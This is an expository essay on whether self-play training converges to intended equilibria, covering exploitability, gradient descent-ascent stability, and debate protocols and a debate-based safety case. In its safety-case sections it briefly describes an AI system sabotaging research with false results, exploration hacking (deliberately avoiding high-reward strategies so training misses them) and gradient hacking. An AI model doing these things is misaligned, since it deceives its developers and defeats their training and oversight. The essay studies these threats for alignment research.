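# Whether adversarial self-play training reaches the equilibrium its designers intended

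## Self-play games and what counts as an equilibrium

Adversarial self-play trains a machine-learning model on a competitive game against itself, an earlier version of itself, or a partner that trains at the same time. Humans need not supply examples of good play, because the result of each game provides the feedback, and the opponent gets stronger as the model improves. Researchers used self-play to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s; AlphaGo, which played Go; and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. More recently, researchers have begun to train language models this way.

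Designers often choose a game for its equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In chess or Go, equilibrium play has no weakness that an opponent can exploit. In debate training, where two models argue before a judge, the designers hope that equilibrium play produces honest answers. Both results depend on training reaching the equilibrium, which the definition of an equilibrium does not guarantee.

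### Games, policies and values

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$ satisfy $u_1 = -u_2$ for every outcome. Chess is zero-sum if a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In tournament chess, a win scores 1 and a draw scores half a point, so the two payoffs add to 1. Subtracting half a point from every score makes the game zero-sum without changing which moves either player prefers. So any game whose payoffs have a constant total counts as zero-sum for strategic purposes.

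A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) includes deterministic policies in its definition, which put probability 1 on one action. The probabilities matter because in many games an opponent can exploit a predictable player, as when someone who always plays rock loses to paper. We write $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's expected payoff when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$.

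A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent. A global equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that for all alternatives $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \;\ge\; u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\ge\; u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*).$$

The right-hand inequality means player 1 cannot gain by switching. The left-hand one means the same for player 2, who wants $u_1$ to be low. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that one exists whenever each player has finitely many pure strategies (complete deterministic plans) and may randomise among them.

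Nash also noted that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors has value zero. Nobody has proved the value of chess, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the common belief that perfect play leads to a draw.

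A player who uses an equilibrium policy gets at least the value on average against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. But an equilibrium policy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move one third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, it scores zero on average, while always playing paper wins every round.

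None of this is safe to assume outside zero-sum games. DiGiovanni and Zell give the example of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Hunting stag together and each hunting rabbit are both equilibria, but the rabbit equilibrium has a fraction of the payoff. Zero-sum games have no such inferior equilibria, but they can have several with the same payoff and quite different behaviour. A designer who cares about behaviour more than the score cannot treat these as interchangeable.

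### Exploitability

Real training runs do not hit an exact equilibrium, so the useful notion is an approximate one: a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching. Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define it as the best payoff player 1 could get against player 2's policy, plus the best payoff player 2 could get against player 1's:

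$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1, \pi_2) \;=\; \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) \;+\; \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the highest payoffs each player could get against the other's current strategy is never negative. Each player can keep their current strategy, so each maximum is at least as large as that player's current payoff, and the current payoffs add up to zero. The sum is therefore the total the players could gain by switching, and it is zero exactly at a global equilibrium.

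Suppose two players in rock-paper-scissors score +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Against this mix, rock beats scissors 30% of the time and loses to paper 30% of the time, so it averages 0. Paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, so it averages 0.1. Scissors averages −0.1. Each player's best response to the other is therefore to always play paper, which earns 0.1. Exploitability is the sum for both players, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

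In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, exploitability can be measured by adding up how much each player could gain by switching to the best response to the other. This total is 0 if both players choose each move one third of the time, and 2 if both always choose rock. The players average zero against each other in both cases. Identical copies do so in any symmetric zero-sum game, so we can't tell how exploitable they are from their score against each other.

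Published exploitability figures follow two conventions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also halves the sum. Under that convention, the example's exploitability is 0.1. Here, exploitability means the whole sum. Authors also differ on $\varepsilon$. Some apply it to each player's gain, and others, including Abe and colleagues, apply it to the total. A total of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies both definitions, because each player's gain is then at most $\varepsilon$ too.

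*Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies judging a policy by its worst case on the grounds that a designer who trains by self-play cannot know which opponents the policy will eventually face.

Enumeration can find a policy's worst case in a game with three moves, but not in Go. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the usual alternative, which is to freeze one player's policy, turning the game into a single-player problem, and train a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning. That opponent can do no better than the true best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on the policy's worst-case loss, apart from sampling error. Large winnings prove that the policy has a weakness, but small ones may only mean that the new opponent was weak.

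### How self-play training works

Training repeats three steps: play, score and update. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues trained on chess, shogi and Go, follows these steps. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of the final result.

To play a game, the program runs a search at every turn, simulating continuations that the network rates as promising. The search returns its own move probabilities, $q$, and the program picks a move from those. It does this for both sides. At the end the rules score the game as $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The update then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce

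$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; q^{\top} \log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the prediction towards the actual result and the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, while the last term keeps the weights small. The next games use the new weights. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such updates, starting from random play.

Nothing in the loop computes a best response or measures exploitability. Each update improves play against the current opposition, and then the opposition changes.

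Self-play methods differ most in which opponent the learner trains against. AlphaZero always plays against its latest version. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best player so far and replaced that player only when a newer one won more than 55% of games against it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) observes that training against the latest version works well when skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive game like rock-paper-scissors, the learner can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

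One remedy is to include past versions of the agent as opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest weights and 20% against past versions. This was meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor loses the ability to play well against others. Each past version had a quality score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so training increasingly favoured old versions that could still win. Fictitious self-play, a simpler scheme, samples all past versions equally.

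A more elaborate approach keeps a population of policies and treats the choice among them as a game. The double oracle algorithm finds an equilibrium of this smaller game, computes a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix, adds it to the population and repeats. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, which is also the equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm doesn't cycle because rock is still in the population when scissors is added. However, it relies on exact best responses, which reinforcement learning can only approximate in large games.

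Designers must also decide whether the players are two separate networks or one network in both roles. Language-model self-play often uses one. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained single models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, using a system prompt to tell the model which player it was. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Sharing one network saves memory and means the opponent improves as the player does, but every game then trains the same weights towards opposite goals. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average of reward for each game and role, and reinforced only the difference between each reward and that average. Without this, their models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

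A careless implementation of self-play can prevent the policy from learning anything. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that this happens when the training algorithm scores the same output in both roles and normalises the scores together. The output then earns $r$ in one role and $-r$ in the other, so the two contributions to the weight update cancel exactly. Using separate copies of the policy avoids the problem.

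Sharing a network also makes the definition of an equilibrium harder to apply, because the definition assumes that one player changes while the other stays fixed. This is possible when each player has its own network, but a change to shared weights can alter both players at once. It may help the model as first player and hurt it as second.

### Policies, moves and weights

An equilibrium in the sense above is a property of whole policies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and it specifies that its equilibrium is over model weights or policies, not over strategies in individual rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the loser of any round would have done better with a different move, but the players may still be in equilibrium, because equilibrium depends on the probabilities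 with which they choose their moves.

When a model answers many questions, its payoff is an average over all of them. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and neither player can raise its average payoff by more than $\varepsilon = 0.01$ by switching policies. A player could still lose on one question in two hundred where a better policy would have won, because a 2-point swing on 0.5% of questions changes the average by only 0.01. If those questions are the important ones, a small $\varepsilon$ offers little assurance that the policy is adequate.

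A network's weights determine its policy, but many settings of the weights can give the same policy. OpenAI Five contained a leftover block of 128 learned numbers that added nothing to what the network could represent, because adjusting another part of the network would have had the same effect. While debugging, a team member found that with all 128 set to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse. Gradient descent had not found this stronger policy, even though changing these few numbers was enough to reach it. The team never learned why zero was special, but they suspected that training had missed the improvement because it barely changed the reward, which gave credit for more than winning.

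An equilibrium is also less certain to exist when the players' strategies are network weights. Nash's proof relies on the expected payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, but the payoff is generally not linear in a network's weights, and a network of limited size cannot represent every policy. Buhl and colleagues therefore list the existence of a suitable pair of models, achievable with a realistic amount of compute, as a claim that needs its own proof.

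### The question in four links

Given a game with an equilibrium that the designers want, the claim that self-play will deliver it comes apart into four links:

1. Training settles. The policies stop changing, instead of cycling or drifting.
2. The place where they settle is a local equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by a small change to its own weights.
3. That local equilibrium is also a global one, at least approximately, so that no other policy, however different, would gain more than a little.
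4. The global equilibrium is the intended one, with the behaviour for whose sake the designers chose the game.

"Settles" has to refer to the policies themselves, since those are what a developer deploys. Abe and colleagues note that for some standard algorithms, the average of the policies over training approaches an equilibrium while the actual policies keep circling it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed debate as a training method, conceded that its authors knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play.

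How hard each link is to establish depends on the game. In chess the last link needs almost no argument, because the designers want strong play and a policy that guarantees the value of the game is strong by any reasonable standard. In debate the last link depends on the judge. If the judge decided every debate by tossing a fair coin, every pair of policies, honest or not, would be a global equilibrium with zero exploitability.

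## The argument that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium

Debate is a method for training models on questions whose answers humans cannot check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Each model maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Nobody assigns the models opposite sides, and they may give the same answer.

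Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last point in dispute, not everything that could be said about the two places. If every bad answer has a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise, bad answers lose to a strong opponent, so the best policy is to give good ones.

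The reason to expect honesty at equilibrium therefore depends on what Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They think whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that both models tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and, separately, that some version of gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium.

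The debate theorem concerns only the game. It replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a power of the question's length. If both models play optimally, this judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

In a debate about counting primes, for example, Alice states how many primes there are below $2^n$ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about $n$ splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. This lets the judge settle a count over $2^n$ numbers in about $n$ steps. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes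 he has unlimited computing power to find out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two players, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The players were search programs with full access to the judge and learned nothing by self-play, so the result is evidence that honesty usually wins this game, but not that training would find the honest strategy.

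### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest model can exploit the limited computing power of real models by splitting a false argument into steps so that neither model can find the bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the game so that the opponent doesn't need to find the bad step.

One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks the argument for its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it into further subclaims. This repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a human to judge. In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous one in the direction the prover predicted,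 and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

An estimator that cannot locate a flaw can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover gains only if it can tell where that doubt is misplaced. If the prover cannot distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, it gets almost no reward from these rounds on average. Its only other reward is a small one at the start, which it gets if its answer matches a yes or no drawn at random according to the estimator's probability for the original question. Against such an estimator, the prover gets that reward most often by answering correctly, which is the reason to expect correct answers at equilibrium.

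The argument requires stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\delta$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies find this is wrong only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, because one bad step can ruin it. If the prover has no stable argument for a true answer, it loses, so the protocol rejects some correct answers but still gives no advantage to false ones.

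The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator then plays a best response to it. In a zero-sum game where the players may randomise, the prover still gets the ordinary value despite committing first. The order matters here because Brown-Cohen and colleagues can construct a suitable estimator only for a fixed prover.

Let $d$ be the number of levels in the argument and $\alpha$ the most that either player could still gain by switching policy. Suppose that, on all but a tiny fraction of questions, some available prover can answer every subclaim and its arguments are stable. Then

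$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[\text{the prover answers correctly}] > 1 - 5\varepsilon.$$

If $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, provided that neither player could gain more than about 0.00004 points by changing strategy. The tolerance is so small because the starting reward is only 1/256 of a point, so a prover that gets 1% of questions wrong gives up only about 0.00004 points on average. The last round, by contrast, can be worth a whole point. The stakes have to rise so that an honest prover who loses points early can win them back once the estimator contradicts itself.

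### The safety case

In May 2025 Buhl and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a safety case around debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers a hypothetical AI system that does AI research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers.

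*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for writing safety cases to justify a finished system, when safety-critical industries have long used them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues partly meet this criticism, because their plan has debate training continue during deployment.

Their argument has four key claims. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game (C2.1). In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes on at most a small fraction of questions (C2.2). Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment (C2.3), and errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome (C1.2). To support C2.1 they offer three premises:

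- C3.1: an efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium exists.
- C3.2: training has converged to a local equilibrium.
- C3.3: that local equilibrium is an approximate global equilibrium.

C3.2 combines two links that can break separately: training settles, and it settles at a local equilibrium.

### Existence

For C3.1, Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof. The PSPACE theorem is not enough because it assumes unlimited computing power. They ask instead that the estimator need only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. The proof was promised but not yet available when they wrote, because the prover-estimator paper had not appeared.

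Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since shown that for every prover there is a good enough estimator of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round, $n$ the length of the question and $\eta$ the permitted slack in the payoff. The size counts elementary steps, each of which may run the prover once. For a fixed $q$ this is polynomial in $n$, as the safety case requires. It can still be enormous. In the example above $\eta$ is about 0.00004, so the factor $1/\eta^2$ alone is about 650 million. This is an upper bound, and a much smaller estimator may be good enough, but nobody should read "polynomial" as "affordable".

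The theorem assumes that some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly. No theorem about the game can establish whether a network of a given size can do that for questions in AI research.

Even a complete existence proof would not show how to find the models. To construct the estimator, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uniform probabilities, look for any test the prover could use to distinguish them from the true answers, adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, and repeat. The process ends after few enough steps that the resulting estimator is small. But every step requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain, so the algorithm, in their words, "cannot be run". Buhl and colleagues had already listed as an open problem whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

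### Convergence to a local equilibrium

The evidence for C3.2 takes up one sentence of the safety case. A developer would observe diminishing returns from training and check that the outputs look "at least roughly reasonable".

Neither observation tests whether the models have reached a local equilibrium. That would require freezing one model and checking whether the other can raise its payoff through a small change to its weights. Returns can diminish because the learning rate is too low, or because both models are still improving and their gains cancel. Inspecting the outputs is not enough either, because debate is meant for questions where a human cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one by looking.

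*AI safety via debate* describes how debate training might never settle. Both models learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. During the honest phase, a developer could well see reasonable answers and little further improvement, which is all the evidence C3.2 requires.

### From a local to a global equilibrium

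Buhl and colleagues divide C3.3 into three claims: training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time (C4.1), the main way to miss it is exploration hacking (C4.2), and exploration hacking has not happened (C4.3). Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training will not reinforce them.

For C4.1 they cite the fact that tabular Stackelberg games are easy to solve, which they call weak evidence. In a tabular game, both players' strategies and the payoffs can all be listed in a table. If the leader has to commit to a single row, an algorithm can solve the game in one pass by finding the follower's best reply to each row, then choosing the row that gives the leader the highest payoff. The time needed is proportional to the size of the table.

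Debate is not tabular, as Buhl and colleagues point out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible arguments of 100 tokens, and a policy has to assign them probabilities in every possible situation. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, uses a sample of games rather than the full table. Buhl and colleagues accept that this leaves significant uncertainty about whether it can reach the equilibrium in realistic training time. They suggest that debate may be slow to get there because much of what a model has learned may be rules of thumb, and turning these into step-by-step arguments could require very large argument trees.

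The paper calls C4.2 "mostly a hunch" and leaves its evidence box blank. It names two other ways that training could miss the equilibrium. One is gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training process to manipulate it. The paper assumes that its system, which is only slightly superhuman, could not do this. The other is that gradient descent gets stuck in a poor local optimum, and the paper says it has no good evidence against this.

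That second concession weakens the argument more than its placement suggests. C3.3 is the claim that the local equilibrium is as good as a global one, so a poor local optimum is a direct counterexample. Training can settle in one without any scheming, as it did when OpenAI Five's training missed a stronger policy.

For C4.3, the safety case requires exploration guarantees. Buhl and colleagues say there is no robust way to get them, and they call this a major gap. They define the guarantees by the reward the models forgo, whatever the reason, so a guarantee that met this definition would also rule out a poor local optimum, and the hunch would matter less. Some of their proposals, such as experiments to show that a given kind of model is unlikely to hack its exploration, would not provide such a guarantee.

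Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, because an honest prover can always get at least a known minimum. This works only if the estimator is close to a best response. In the earlier example, a prover that gives a false answer receives 1/256 of a point if the estimator assigns probability 1 to that answer being correct, the same as it would receive for a true answer assigned probability 1.

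### Honesty at the equilibrium

Even if everything so far holds, the trained system could still give false answers, because C2.1 is not about truth. C2.2 is. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that would expand every possible argument and counterargument and put every branch before a simulated human judge, which would take too much computation to run. They claim that debate at equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true. The judge's random errors should average out over training, but systematic errors will not.

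If C2.2 fails because the judges share a bias, training that reaches the equilibrium produces models that exploit the bias as well as possible, and a better optimiser makes the answers worse. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that exploration guarantees are much more useful if the developer trusts the reward. If C2.1 fails instead, the honest equilibrium exists but the models have not reached it, so a theorem about the equilibrium does not apply to them. A developer who is 80% sure of C2.1, and 80% sure of C2.2 given C2.1, should be only 64% sure of both.

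The two claims must also use "approximate" in the same sense. A reasonable reader might accept C2.1 on evidence that training came within 0.001 points of equilibrium. But if the proof behind C2.2 requires it to come within 0.00004, the conclusion about honesty does not follow, even though each claim is true by its own definition of "approximate".

### The argument's present strength

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They do not think anyone can yet use it to make a strong case that a system is aligned, though they hope better techniques will change that. Their list of open empirical questions includes whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium at all.

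Later work has strengthened the mathematics of the game more than the case for convergence. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, and they correct both the definition and the proof. This bears on C3.1 and C2.2. They say developers can train with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria", which assumes the convergence that C2.1 has to establish. They add that the safety case has "a lot more holes to fill".

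Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the safety case's four authors, helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, in 2026. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, which is about leaving the institute, that no single bet in alignment is "all that likely to work". Resolution's founders write in their launch post that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. They note that some reinforcement-learning algorithms have been proven to converge to safe behaviour, but that no such proof exists for neural networks, and they do not plan to supply one. They aim instead to prove guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

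## Local equilibria and other points where training can rest

The safety case for debate assumes that once training has settled, the two models are at a local equilibrium. The matching assumption is reasonable for one model trained on one loss, because gradient descent settles at a local minimum under broad conditions. With two models training against each other, the assumption can fail, because training can settle at a point, and return to it after any small disturbance, even though one of the models would gain by moving away.

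Let $x$ be the first player's weights, $y$ the second player's, and $f(x,y)$ a payoff that $x$ tries to make small and $y$ tries to make large. The basic training method is gradient descent-ascent. At each update, $x$ takes a small step down the slope of $f$ while $y$ takes a small step up it. For very small steps, the weights follow

$$x' = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad y' = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y},$$

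where the dash marks the rate of change during training. The weights can rest only at a stationary point, where both slopes are zero. Whether a stationary point is an equilibrium, and whether training returns to it, depends mostly on the second derivatives of $f$.

### Four kinds of stationary point

Suppose each player has a single weight, $x$ for the minimiser and $y$ for the maximiser. Let $a$ be the second derivative of $f$ in $x$, $c$ the second derivative in $y$, and $b$ the mixed derivative. At a point where training can rest, $x$ is at a local minimum if $a$ is positive, and $y$ is at a local maximum if $c$ is negative. $b$ measures how much a change in one player's weight changes the slope that the other player faces.

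At a local equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$,

$$f(x^*, y) \;\le\; f(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; f(x, y^*)$$

for all $x$ near $x^*$ and all $y$ near $y^*$. This requires $a \ge 0$ and $c \le 0$. A differential Nash equilibrium meets the strict version, $a > 0$ and $c < 0$, which guarantees a local equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, note that in almost all smooth games every local equilibrium is of this strict kind. The exceptions include some familiar games, however. In $f = xy$, the point $(0,0)$ is a local equilibrium with $a = c = 0$, and training circles it without getting closer. The same zeros appear in rock-paper-scissors when the weights are the move probabilities themselves, because the payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities.

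A stable point is one to which training returns after a small disturbance. Near a stationary point, the updates multiply the displacement by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -a & -b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix},$$

and the displacement dies away if both eigenvalues have negative real parts. For a matrix of this size, that means $c < a$ and $b^2 > ac$.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, proposed the local minimax point for games in which $x$ moves first and $y$ responds. At such a point, $y$ is at a local maximum, and $x$ cannot gain by a small move once $y$ has made its best small response. Formally, $x^*$ is a local minimum of

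$$g_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\lvert y - y^*\rvert \le \varepsilon} f(x,y)$$

for every small enough $\varepsilon$. The strict second-derivative test is $c < 0$ and $a - b^2/c > 0$. The term $-b^2/c$ is the curvature that $y$'s response adds to $x$'s problem, so a large enough response can turn a hill into a valley.

| Point | Second-derivative condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local equilibrium | $a \ge 0$ and $c \le 0$ (necessary, not sufficient) | Neither player gains by a small move if the other stays put |
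| Differential Nash equilibrium | $a > 0$ and $c < 0$ | Each player loses by any small move of its own |
| Stable point | $c < a$ and $b^2 > ac$ | Training returns after a small disturbance |
| Strict local minimax point, $x$ first | $c < 0$ and $b^2 > ac$ | $x$ loses by any small move once $y$ has responded |

A differential Nash equilibrium passes all the other tests, because if $a > 0 > c$, then $c < a$ and $ac < 0 \le b^2$. Jin and colleagues also prove that every local equilibrium, strict or not, is a local minimax point. The converses are false, and neither being stable nor being a local minimax point implies the other.

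When each player has many weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are matrices. The condition $a > 0$ then means that $a$ is positive definite, so $f$ curves upwards in every direction $x$ can move. Likewise, $c < 0$ means that $c$ is negative definite, so $f$ curves downwards in every direction $y$ can move. At a stable point, every eigenvalue of the combined matrix, with $b^\top$ in the lower left corner, must have a negative real part. At a strict local minimax point, $c$ must be negative definite and $a - b\,c^{-1}b^\top$ must be positive definite.

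### A resting point where one player could gain

Consider the game

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac{3}{2}y^2,$$

for which $a = -1$, $b = 2$ and $c = -3$. Gradient descent-ascent gives

$$x' = x - 2y, \qquad y' = 2x - 3y.$$

The eigenvalues of this system solve $\lambda^2 + 2\lambda + 1 = 0$, so both are $-1$ and training converges to $(0,0)$ from any start. From $(1,0)$, for example, the weights follow $x = (1+2t)e^{-t}$ and $y = 2te^{-t}$. At first $x$ moves away from zero, reaching about 1.21 at $t = 0.5$. But $y$ grows in response and pushes $x$ back toward zero, and by $t = 10$ both are below 0.001.

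The point is nevertheless not a local equilibrium. If $y$ stays at 0, the payoff is $-x^2/2$, and the player who controls $x$ is trying to minimize it. Moving $x$ in either direction lowers the payoff; at $x = 0.1$, it is lower by 0.005. The game has no local equilibrium, since $a = -1$ at every point.

It is a local minimax point. If $x$ moves first, $y$'s best response is $y = 2x/3$, which makes the payoff $x^2/6$. Moving to $x = 0.1$ gained 0.005 when $y$ stayed fixed, but it loses about 0.0017 when $y$ responds.

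The reason training still returns shows up in how fast the weights move away from $(0,0)$ or towards it. For any quadratic zero-sum game with its stationary point there,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2+y^2\right) = -a x^2 + c y^2.$$

The terms in $b$ cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. At a differential Nash equilibrium both remaining terms are negative, so the distance keeps shrinking, which proves that such points attract training. In the example the right-hand side is $x^2 - 3y^2$, so a displacement in $x$ grows and one in $y$ shrinks three times as fast. The mixed term $b$ rotates a displacement in $x$ into $y$, where it shrinks, before it has grown much.

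The same thing can happen when one model plays against its own latest version. Let the model have two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let its payoff against an opponent with weights $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be

$$u(\theta,\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 - \varphi_1^2) - \tfrac{3}{2}(\theta_2^2 - \varphi_2^2) - 2\theta_1\varphi_2 + 2\theta_2\varphi_1.$$

Swapping the players reverses the sign, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game. If each update improves the model against a frozen copy of itself, then $\theta_1' = \theta_1 - 2\theta_2$ and $\theta_2' = 2\theta_1 - 3\theta_2$, which are the equations above with the variables renamed. Self-play settles at $(0,0)$. But a model with weights $(0.1, 0)$ beats the model at $(0,0)$ by 0.005, and one with weights $(1, 0)$ beats it by 0.5. During training, the opponent's updates prevent such a deviation from growing, but a deployed model's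 weights are frozen, so a new opponent can use the deviation to beat it.

### Which points attract training

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, all differential Nash equilibria attract gradient descent-ascent, and weights that start close enough converge to them exponentially fast. They also prove that other points can attract it, using quadratic games with $a > c > 0$ and $b^2 > ac$, such as $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 0.1$. In these games $y$, the maximiser, comes to rest where its payoff is lowest, given the other player's position. Because the conditions are strict inequalities, the result still holds if the payoffs change slightly.

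They also prove that, with random starting weights and small enough steps, training has probability zero of converging to a stationary point that repels it in some directions and attracts it in the others. So, borderline cases aside, convergence establishes only that a run has found a stable point.

The guarantee for differential Nash equilibria depends on the game being zero-sum. Suppose both players minimise the same function, $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. The point $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone, but both gain if they move in opposite directions, and training leaves the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues found equilibria that training moves away from in many randomly drawn linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning.

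Researchers disagree about how much the extra stable points matter in zero-sum games. Mazumdar and colleagues consider them artefacts of the algorithm and undesirable places to end up. Jin and colleagues reply, in effect, that many of them solve a different game, the one in which $x$ moves first. Their argument rests on learning rates. If $y$ learns $\gamma$ times as fast as $x$, the stability condition $c < a$ becomes

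$$c < \frac{a}{\gamma},$$

while $b^2 > ac$ stays the same. As $\gamma$ grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the condition approaches $c < 0$, which is the test for a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues prove this for any number of weights: in the limit, the stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where $y$'s curvature is zero in some direction.

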